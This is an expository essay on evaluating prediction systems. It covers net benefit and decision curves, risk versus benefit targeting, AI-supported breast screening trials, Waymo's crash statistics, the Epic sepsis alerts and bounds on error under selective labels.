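TP is the number of true positives (sick people whom the system flags), FP is the number of false positives, and N is the number of people.

If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, t / (1 − t) is 0.1. System A then has a net benefit of 0.060 − 0.018 × 0.1 = 0.0582, and system B has 0.090 − 0.090 × 0.1 = 0.081. B has the same net benefit as a test that finds 81 sick people in every 1,000 people tested and raises no false alarms. With the same weights, the system with the higher net benefit always has the lower expected loss, because L = M × (π − NB).

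According to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, Peirce defined the utility of a prediction method before the idea had its current name. He took the profit from the method's true positives, subtracted the loss from its false positives, and divided by the number of cases. In most medical decisions nobody can measure the profit or the loss, but dividing the formula by the profit leaves only their ratio, which doctors can estimate.

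*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) illustrates this with 100 men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer. Twenty-five have an aggressive tumour. If doctors biopsy all 100, they find all 25 tumours and put 75 men through an unnecessary procedure. If they used a new blood marker to decide whom to biopsy, they would biopsy only 72 men, 22 of whom have the tumour. This would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss three aggressive tumours.

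Suppose a urologist is willing to do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. Nine of those biopsies are unnecessary, so t / (1 − t) is 1/9.

- Biopsy for everyone: 0.25 − 0.75 × 1/9 = 0.167
- Biopsy if the marker is positive: 0.22 − 0.50 × 1/9 = 0.164

The marker is slightly worse than having no marker. For a urologist who would do at most five biopsies to find one cancer, the weight is 1/4 and the marker is better, scoring 0.095 compared with 0.0625 without it. The two strategies tie when a missed cancer is as bad as 25/3, or about 8.3, unnecessary biopsies. The marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% are not enough to determine which strategy is better.

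The calculation can also include the harm of the test. If a model needs a magnetic resonance scan, the doctor says how many scans she would order to find one cancer if the test were perfect. If she says 30, the evaluator subtracts 1/30, or 0.033, from the model's net benefit. The scan is therefore not worth doing if, before this deduction, the model's net benefit is only 0.02 higher than that of models that don't need the scan.

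### From prediction to outcome

The harm of a missed case depends on how much treatment would have helped the patient. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a side effect that is just as bad. For every hundred patients with a 10% risk, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one side effect, so 10% is the threshold at which its benefit and harm are equal. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth instead, the hospital would have to lower the threshold to 5%, even though the program that predicts heart attacks was the same.

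A prediction helps people only through what someone does with it. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, describe four steps from prediction to outcome. The prediction is a probability, such as a 30% risk of sepsis. The assessment turns it into a category, such as "high risk", which makes the program page a nurse. The decision is what the nurse or doctor then does, and the outcome is what happens to the patient. An organisation that introduces a system also changes the rules around these steps, for example by requiring judges to give a written reason when they depart from a risk score.

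Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis, all of whom will come to serious harm without early treatment. The program flags 90 of them, nurses act on 60% of the alerts, and early treatment works for 30% of those who get it. The system then prevents

100 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 16.2 harms

Raising the program's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would prevent less than one more. If nurses acted on 80% of the alerts, the system would prevent 21.6. If the more sensitive program raised so many false alarms that nurses acted on only 55% of its alerts, the number would fall to 15.7, leaving patients worse off. Raji and colleagues report that the Epic Sepsis Model's many false alarms led to distrust and alert fatigue.

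An autonomous system's output starts the treatment directly, without the nurse's step. The prediction alone still can't make the treatment effective. Wisconsin's dropout predictions seem to have done little for pupils. But Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a programme that used data to direct academic advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The students and research methods differ, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the value of advising.

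In some cases a good prediction is enough to make a decision. In an example from Raji and colleagues, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because they already know that umbrellas keep people dry. An agency is in the same position when it already knows what its help does for each kind of person. If it doesn't, even a perfect forecast of who will come to harm doesn't show whom it should help.

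### Highest risk or largest gain

The thresholds so far have assumed that the hospital can treat everyone who is above them. Many agencies have a fixed number of places and must choose who gets one. They can do this in two ways. Write Y(0) for the harm a person would suffer without help, Y(1) for the harm she would suffer with it, and X for what the agency knows about her. Risk targeting gives the places to people with the highest expected harm if nobody helps them:

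risk = E[Y(0) | X]

Benefit targeting gives them to people for whom help is expected to prevent the most harm:

gain = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

Suppose a city has 100 places in a programme that helps people keep their homes. In one group, help lowers the risk of homelessness from 60% to 55%. In another, it lowers the risk from 30% to 10%. Giving all the places to the first group prevents 5 cases of homelessness, and giving them to the second prevents 20. A utilitarian who counts each case equally will choose the second group.

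American homelessness services have mostly ranked people by risk. Raji and colleagues describe the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that scores a person's vulnerability, meaning how likely she is to become homeless again within two years without extra housing support. Many local services adopted it after the federal government required them to use a formal system for setting priorities. By adopting an existing tool, they chose to rank people by risk rather than by how much they would gain from support. They should have discussed that trade-off openly.

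One reason to still help the first group is the moral view that harms to people who are already worse off should count for more. For that view to favor the first group in the city's case, preventing a case of homelessness there would have to count at least four times as much as preventing one in the second group. Someone might also hold that people in the greatest danger have a claim to help whether or not it does the most good, a view that is not utilitarian and that estimates of gains can't refute.

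A utilitarian may also choose the first group because she doubts the estimates. A city can use its old records to predict who will become homeless. But to find out who gains from help, it has to compare similar people who did and didn't get it, preferably in a randomised trial, and few cities have run one. If the estimated 20-point gain came from a small or biased study, the real difference between the groups could be much smaller.

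Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared risk targeting with benefit targeting on data from five randomised trials. The trials covered capital grants to very poor families in India, job training, small classes in Tennessee kindergartens, acupuncture for headaches and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to gain somewhat more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. When the researchers predicted each person's gain using the information an agency would have, benefit targeting clearly beat risk targeting only in the Tennessee trial.

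They then simulated a much better model by giving it information about the participants' actual outcomes. With this model, benefit targeting did substantially better in all five trials. It usually stayed ahead even after the researchers selectively removed data to imitate the bias of ordinary records. Where benefit targeting worked, risk targeting typically became the better choice only if an evaluator gave someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th.

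No agency can see outcomes in advance, so the simulation shows what benefit targeting could achieve with much better data. An agency with only weak evidence about gains does little harm by ranking people by risk, and in most of the five trials ranking by risk would probably have done better than choosing at random.

When places are scarce, a strict ranking of either kind can also exclude whole categories of people. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare it with a system that reserves a share of the places for each category. Suppose 50 people have high need, 100 have medium need and 150 have low need. With 100 places, a strict ranking serves everyone with high need, half of those with medium need and nobody with low need. With 50 places, it serves only the people with high need. Reserving 50%, 30% and 20% of those 50 places for high, medium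 and low need would serve 15 people with medium need and 10 with low need, but would turn away half of those with high need.

Reserved shares reduce welfare if the agency knows that people at the top of its ranking gain the most. Moon and Guha assume that everyone in the category where the places run out has an equal chance of getting one. Drawing lots in that category is in effect a small randomised trial. If the agency doesn't know who gains the most, the trial could help it estimate gains, at least for people near the cut-off.

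### Where the weights come from

Weights most often come from the judgment of professionals. Vickers and his co-authors give an example of how a urologist might reason about prostate biopsies. His own threshold is a cancer risk of about 10%, and some colleagues act at 6% or 7%. He thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because biopsies cause an infection in about 4% of cases. Some older patients might hold out until 15%, but he can't imagine many refusing at 20%. This kind of reasoning takes little effort and draws on experience, but the patient is the one who will have the biopsy or the cancer.

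Evaluators can also work out the weights implied by officials' existing decisions. A judge who jails every defendant whose risk of missing court is above 20% treats a missed court date as four times as bad as jailing someone who would have turned up. An office that pays only when it is 95% sure that a claimant qualifies treats a wrong payment as 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. These ratios are useful mainly for testing the thresholds. If no one in the office would defend the ratio of 19, the office should change its threshold. The ratios are poor evidence of what the weights should be, because officials may have chosen the threshold out of habit or to protect their budget.

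Surveys can gather views on these weights from a wider group. Sharma and Wilder mention a study by Kube and colleagues, who asked decision-makers whether limited housing support should go to the most vulnerable households or to those best able to make use of intensive help. Claimants and taxpayers could answer similar questions. A survey can show what people prefer, but those preferences may rest on mistaken beliefs about how an eviction or an operation affects a person's life.

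Health economists use surveys to build a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health. If people regard ten years with some condition as equal to eight years in full health, a year with that condition counts as 0.8. Suppose a patient loses half a QALY on average from a missed cancer, and an unnecessary biopsy takes away a twentieth of one, about 18 days in full health. A missed cancer then counts ten times as much as an unnecessary biopsy. QALYs have the same unit for everyone, which a sum of welfare requires, but they cover only health. They don't measure the harm of losing a flat or spending a month in jail, except through effects on health.

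Money covers almost everything. An economist can estimate what people would pay to avoid each error, and then set the result directly against the cost of the system. In health care, one common measure is

net monetary benefit = λ × QALYs gained − cost

where λ is the amount that the health service is willing to pay for one QALY. The weakness is the one behind New York's $19 a day for a defendant's liberty: people with little money can't offer much. An evaluator who wants to measure welfare has to correct for income before adding such sums together.

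### When the weights are disputed

Critics of net benefit object that the weights are subjective. *Decision curve analysis revisited* concedes that the ratio of the two harms typically varies between clinicians and between patients. Vickers and his co-authors reply that nobody can use a prediction without some threshold. If a program estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 40% and no one can say whether that is high or low, the program can't guide a decision. They propose calculating net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds and plotting the results in a graph called a decision curve.

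Many disputes about weights therefore don't affect the choice of system. People who disagree about whether a miss is as bad as 5 or 50 false alarms can still agree to buy system B, because B is the best of the four options at any weight between 2.4 and 81. The evaluator only needs to establish that the right weight lies in that range, which is much easier than finding its exact value.

When Van Calster and colleagues discussed the ovarian tumour model with clinicians from several countries, the clinicians' thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means that missing a malignant tumour is as bad as 19 unnecessary advanced operations, while a 40% threshold means it is only as bad as 1.5. If opinions about the hospital's screening system varied that much, people would still disagree about which version to use, because B would be better for everyone with a threshold below about 29% and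 A for everyone above it.

Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the expected loss over the plausible range, from a lower threshold a to an upper threshold b:

average loss = 1 / (b − a) × ∫ₐᵇ L(t) dt

L(t) is the expected loss when the errors have the weights that make t the right threshold, scaled so that F is t and M is 1 − t. Averaged over thresholds from 5% to 40%, the expected loss per 1,000 people is about 35 for system A and 28 for system B.

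The range of thresholds over which loss is averaged can change which model ranks best. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer, to guide who should take tamoxifen, a drug that helps to prevent it. Experts have recommended the drug at risks above 1.66%, 2% or 3%, so a missed case counts as much as 59, 49 or 32 unnecessary prescriptions. The researchers had trained one of the models for a 2% threshold. It was the worst of the four when averaged over all possible thresholds, but the best between 1.66% and 3%, where its loss was about 18% below that of the others. The narrow range is the better guide here because almost no one would wait for a 50% risk before prescribing tamoxifen.

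An average also hides disagreement between patients. System B has the better average in the hospital's case, although patients with a threshold of 35% would be better off with A. The average also gives every threshold in the range the same weight, however many patients hold it. A hospital should therefore publish both the average and the threshold at which the ranking changes. More data on the two systems won't remove the disagreement, because patients who know exactly how often each system errs may still differ about how bad the errors are. Patients using a decision aid can apply their own thresholds to their own risks, but an autonomous system that doesn't ask them applies a threshold that someone else chose.

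## Narrow tasks with outcomes that can be counted

Expected loss and net benefit both start from counts, such as how many cancers a system found and how many false alarms it raised. For some narrow tasks, an evaluator can get the counts by letting the system work and recording what happens to people. This gives reliable results under five conditions:

- **Agreed outcome.** People accept what counts as success. A biopsy settles whether a lump is cancer, and nobody disputes that a broken spine is bad.
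- **Short delay.** The outcome appears while the evaluator can still act on it.
- **Nearly complete records.** The evaluator learns the outcome for almost every case, whatever the system decided.
- **Fair baseline.** Someone or something else decided similar cases, under similar circumstances.
- **Many similar cases.** There are enough of them that luck can't explain the difference.

The New York bail study lacked complete records because nobody could observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Breast screening and driverless cars come closer to meeting all five conditions, at least for some important outcomes.

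### Breast screening with AI support

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), which two radiologists normally read. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a program could reduce the radiologists' work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

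A radiologist therefore read every scan in both groups. The program was a decision aid for judging whether a woman had cancer, and it decided by itself only how many radiologists would read each scan. A scheme like this can save at most half of the readings.

Reading workload fell by 44%, close to that limit. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, a ratio of 1.29. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, was 1.09 to 1.51. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had found 6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that chance could still just about explain because cancer is so rare among screened women.

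Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily make women better off. Some tumours would never have caused trouble, and surgery for one of these overdiagnosed cancers harms a woman without helping her. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be aggressive, and they include the missed cancers that do the most harm.

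### Why the trial did not show a 12% reduction

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. Lund University announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and AusDoc made the same claim in a headline.

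In the trial, 82 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, compared with 93 in the other group. That count is correct for these women, but it doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers, because the difference could be due to chance. If the program made no difference, each of the 175 women was about equally likely to be in either group, as if assigned by a coin toss. The gap between heads and tails in 175 tosses has a standard deviation of √175, or about 13, so chance alone would produce a gap of 11 or more about 41% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 18%.

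The researchers had instead designed the trial to test whether AI support is worse by more than 20%, a margin they had fixed in advance. The program would pass if the whole confidence interval lay below 1.20. The upper end was 1.18, so it passed. Statisticians call this result non-inferiority.

Like every threshold, the margin contains a value judgment. Twenty percent of 1.76 is 0.35 per 1,000, so the researchers were willing to accept up to one additional interval cancer for about every 2,800 women. A health service short of radiologists may well think this risk worth taking to cut readings by 44%, particularly since the best estimate is that interval cancers fell. A service with plenty of radiologists would gain less from the reduction.

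The trial's figures for sensitivity look like stronger evidence. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, a gap that luck would rarely produce, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But nobody can count every cancer in a screened population. The reported figures match the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

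Any additional cancer found at screening raises this number, even a harmless one. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Even if AI support prevents 35% of interval cancers, the most favourable value in the confidence interval, the reduction is only 0.6 per 1,000. Without AI support, most of the additional tumours would therefore probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Later screening would have caught some of them, perhaps at a worse stage, and others might never have caused harm.

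Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Deaths would take many more years to count, so the outcome that matters most to the women does not meet the condition of a short delay. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptions.

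### Reading without a radiologist

A second Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing an autonomous system. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and a program read the scans of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Nobody making a first reading saw the other results. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The researchers could then work out what would have happened if only some of the three had done the first reading:

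| First reading by | Cancers found | Women recalled | Recalled without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,556 | 1,295 |
| AI alone | 246 | 861 | 615 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1,716 | 1,447 |

AI alone found four fewer cancers than two radiologists and spared 764 healthy women a recall. On these counts, it was better unless missing a cancer is more than 764 / 4 = 191 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. But the confidence interval includes the possibility that AI alone finds 7% fewer cancers, which would be 17 or 18 in this group. In that case, two radiologists would be better if a missed cancer is more than about 44 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, and people who agree about the counts could easily disagree about whether it is.

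"AI alone" describes only the first reading, because radiologists still made every decision to recall a woman. They also knew when the program had flagged a scan that two colleagues had passed. Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more inclined to dismiss the program's warnings, so the study may understate how many cancers the program can find. Dismissing those warnings could also have kept recalls low. If a hospital dropped the first two radiologists, those deciding on recalls would no longer have their colleagues' judgment to rely on, and recalls might fall by less than the study's 47%.

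The study's records were also incomplete, because only women whose scans were flagged could go on to a biopsy and nobody checked the rest for cancer. Every woman had all three readings, so a later count of interval cancers can't show which combination of readers would have led to fewer of them. MASAI could compare interval cancers because its two groups consisted of different women.

Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, told AuntMinnie in 2023 that AI could now assist and replace radiologists' readings. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* and concluded that AI is ready to be a second reader and to sort scans, but not to replace the radiologist. The Stockholm results support Strand's claim for the first reading at one hospital with experienced staff. Neither Swedish study covers a service in which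 no radiologist looks at the scans.

A hospital elsewhere can't assume it will get the same results. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of programs reading alone. The average score was 0.89 on the ranking measure, where random guessing scores 0.5, but a new screening service could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96. They recommend that each service test a program on its own patients first.

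Fully autonomous diagnosis does exist for a simpler question. Sánchez describes a trial in which a program checked 900 people with diabetes for eye damage, and no specialist reviewed its answers. It detected 87.2% of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without damage.

The human baseline can also change once a program is in use. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez cites, doctors' detection rate for growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had routinely used AI. This was a single study with no control group, but if radiologists lose skill in the same way, a comparison with the radiologists of 2021 will understate how necessary the program has become.

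### Driverless cars

Driving takes more varied skills than reading a scan, but the destination is fixed and everyone agrees that a crash is bad. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash figures. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They can ask a remote worker for information in unusual situations, but the car does the driving. The approximate counts below follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports:

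| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |

With only three crashes, Waymo may have been lucky. A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have a small chance of recording only three. But 8.8 is 85% below 58, so luck can't explain most of the difference.

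The first column of figures is the baseline, which Waymo's researchers constructed from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Because dense districts have more crashes, they weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. The counts include every crash of the relevant kind in which a moving Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

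They also had to count vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo's figures record how often one of its cars is in a crash, so they should be compared with how often a human-driven car is in one. Crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with the number of human crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

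The researchers raised the human figure for crashes with any injury because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the expected number of crashes falls from 1,020 to about 690, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The researchers made no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 rear-end crashes that caused an injury, when human drivers would have had 169. For crashes between vehicles at intersections, the figures are 15 and 404. A careful driver can do less to prevent being hit from behind. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) describes a human driver who ran into the back of a Waymo car while it was yielding to a pedestrian.

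### Checks and criticisms

All of these figures come from Waymo's own analysis. Outsiders can check part of it, since federal rules require the company to report its crashes and it publishes the data behind its results, but the mileage comes from Waymo itself. Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper that used the same methods at 56.7 million miles, found clear reductions in all three outcomes and no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse.

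Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for human drivers in general and 90% lower than those for people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo took part in this research too, so the check isn't fully independent.

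The average driver may be the wrong baseline, because some human drivers are drunk and a passenger who doesn't take a Waymo might take an ordinary taxi with a sober driver. Waymo says that nobody publishes suitable figures for taxis or for sober drivers. A rough test is to assume that a sober taxi driver has only half as many serious crashes as the average driver. The expected number would then be 29, and Waymo's three would still be 90% lower.

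Some of Waymo's miles add crashes without replacing human driving, because the cars sometimes drive empty and a passenger might otherwise have taken the train or stayed at home. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so the service reduces injury crashes as long as at least 18% of its miles replace human driving. The actual share is probably well above that, since Waymo competes with ordinary ride-hailing.

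A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that every software update may invalidate the experience gained with earlier versions. The company can also choose a flattering baseline, and a good total can hide particular dangers. Waymo replies to the first point that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. That was a serious problem when the fleet was small, but it matters less now. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March, so it drove about 50 million in the next three months. Human drivers would have about 11 serious crashes over that distance. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, this would be clear from the crashes within a few months, although some people would already have been hurt.

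Waymo's breakdown of injury crashes partly addresses the worry about hidden dangers. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, those that injured cyclists by 86%, and those that injured motorcyclists by 82%. Analysts cited by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The data come from cities that get hardly any snow, and they exclude freeways. The results are at most a reason to expect that the cars would do well on other roads and in other climates.

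### How much driving it takes to learn about deaths

Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without one. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time.

Statisticians have a shortcut for cases like this, the rule of three. Suppose an event happens at a rate of λ per mile, where λ is very small. The chance of avoiding it for one mile is 1 − λ, and the chance of avoiding it for n miles is

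(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3 / n

After n miles without an event, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 / n. Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, so the limit there is 3 / 8.6, or 0.35 per million miles. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record can't yet show that Waymo has serious crashes less often than people do. Waymo also had none in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, where the limit is 0.045, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15.

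Deaths are far rarer than serious crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. They estimated that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

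That is the easiest version of the test. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. To have an 80% chance of showing that cars with a death rate 20% below the human one are safer, they would need more than 11 billion miles. The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved.

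Driverless Future, a blog, argues that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. It gives figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths, which would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 300 million. Counting vehicles, as Waymo does for other crashes, would lower the requirement again because many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle, but neither choice changes its order of magnitude.

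Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that seemed out of reach in 2016. Metzger counted three fatal collisions involving its cars by late August 2026, none of which had been judged Waymo's fault. In Dallas that month, an SUV hit a man who had entered the road, and he fell into the path of a Waymo car, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*. The company says its car had detected him and slowed to about 5 miles an hour.

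Each death raises the distance a fleet has to cover. Kalra and Paddock give a general version of their formula, which leads to these figures:

| Deaths so far | Highest plausible rate after n miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 711 million |

At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, the same as the number of fatal collisions involving Waymo. Three collisions over this distance are consistent with a true rate of 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles, so Waymo's cars could be involved in anywhere from a fifth to three times as many deaths as the national average. The comparison is also crude because the national figure includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and the three collisions include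 at least one from after June.

It may seem unfair to count collisions that other people caused. But the human rate includes them as well, and removing them from only one side would bias the comparison. If we count only deaths that were Waymo's fault, there are none, and the rule of three gives a limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles. The human rate for deaths that the driver caused must be lower than 1.09, so this limit doesn't show an improvement either. (Who should answer for a crash is a separate question from how many there are.)

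Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, so it doesn't report them separately and relies on indirect evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The 95% reduction in serious crashes also suggests that fewer people will die. This assumes that about the same share of serious crashes is fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, which nobody can check yet with so few crashes. More driving data can't determine how safe a car should be before a company may release it.

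### Sepsis alerts

The Epic Sepsis Model performed far worse in an outside test than its reported results had suggested, even though predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seems like an ideal narrow task. Hospitals treat many patients, keep detailed records and usually know within days who became seriously ill.

The model's reported score on the ranking measure was over 0.80, according to Raji and colleagues, but it scored 0.63 in the external validation that Sánchez reviews. In that test, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. The same number of alerts at random would have caught 18%.

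Sepsis predictions are harder to score reliably than breast screening results. No single test confirms sepsis the way a biopsy confirms cancer, so the score depends partly on which definition the evaluator uses. Treatment also changes the records. If a doctor suspects an infection and gives antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and a correct warning then looks like a false alarm. Raji and colleagues warn that past decisions can also affect the outcomes from which a model learns.

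The evaluation also lacked a comparison with existing care. A score of 0.80 or 0.63 compares the model with chance, but the alternative in a hospital is a nurse or doctor who is already watching the patient. An alert helps only if it comes before they would have noticed the problem. A model could therefore score very well without helping anyone if staff were already treating every patient it identified.

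Staff were badly placed to discover the failure. A nurse can recognise a false alarm at one bedside, but she can't tell from her own shift that the program misses two thirds of all cases. Finding that out requires someone to add up the cases, and Sánchez notes that routine use did not reveal the problem. Waymo, by contrast, must report its crashes to a federal agency.

A hospital can run the model silently for a few months and compare its warnings with what happens to its own patients, rather than rely on the reported score. This would test the predictions but not the benefit of the alerts, because nobody would act on them. To measure the benefit, the hospital could switch the alerts on in one ward after another, in random order, and compare patients before and after. Sánchez describes such a trial of an AI tool for stroke care, so the method is practical even in an emergency. The hospital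 would count deaths and serious harm among all the patients on a ward, which also avoids the dispute about who had sepsis.

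## Why the outcomes of independent decisions are hard to measure

A hospital can count the deaths on a ward whatever its sepsis program predicts, but the outcomes of independent decisions are often harder to measure. If the benefit office lets its system choose whether to pay a claimant, ask her for documents or open a fraud investigation, the office sees only what followed the chosen option, not what would have followed the other two. The most important effects may also take years to appear, and officials may disagree about whether a result was good.

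### Outcomes that nobody can record

The records in the New York bail study showed missed court dates only for defendants whom judges had released because they seemed safe, a problem called selective labels. Researchers can still use such records to calculate limits on a program's error rate.

Suppose judges release 800 of 1,000 defendants. An evaluator wants to know how often a program correctly labels defendants as low or high risk.

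| Program's label | Released, came to court | Released, missed court | Jailed, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 630 | 70 | 50 |
| High risk | 50 | 50 | 150 |

Among the released defendants, the program made 70 + 50 = 120 errors, a rate of 15%. If it was right about everyone in jail, its error rate for all 1,000 is 12%. If it was wrong about all of them, the rate is 32%. In general, if r is the share of people released and e is the error rate among them,

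r × e ≤ overall error rate ≤ r × e + (1 − r)

The gap between the two bounds equals the share of people in jail, so more records of the same kind will not narrow it. The gap is even wider for the 250 people labeled high-risk, of whom between 50 and 200 (20% to 80%) would have missed court.

To get tighter bounds, an evaluator has to assume something about the people in jail. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) limits how much people with and without a recorded outcome can differ when the rest of their records match. Suppose jailed defendants would have missed court at least as often as released defendants with the same label, and at most 20 percentage points more often. The program then made between 50 and 90 errors about the people in jail, and its overall error rate is between 17% and 21%. The 15% error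 rate among released defendants underestimates the overall rate because the program errs most often about people it labels high risk, and judges had jailed most of them.

The 20 points are a guess about what judges noticed that the records leave out. Rambachan and colleagues also ask how wrong such a guess would have to be to overturn a conclusion. They studied loan applications to a large Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes, and calculated how far applicants without a loan would have to differ from borrowers for this gap to disappear. If a difference that large is implausible, the gap is probably real.

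An evaluator who only needs to compare two programs can sometimes ignore the missing outcomes. If a rival program gives the 200 people in jail the same labels but makes only 100 errors about the released defendants, it makes 20 fewer errors whatever the people in jail would have done. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) can show from incomplete records, for some measures of accuracy and fairness, that a better program is possible. They construct a replacement that is more accurate for both of the groups they compare and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

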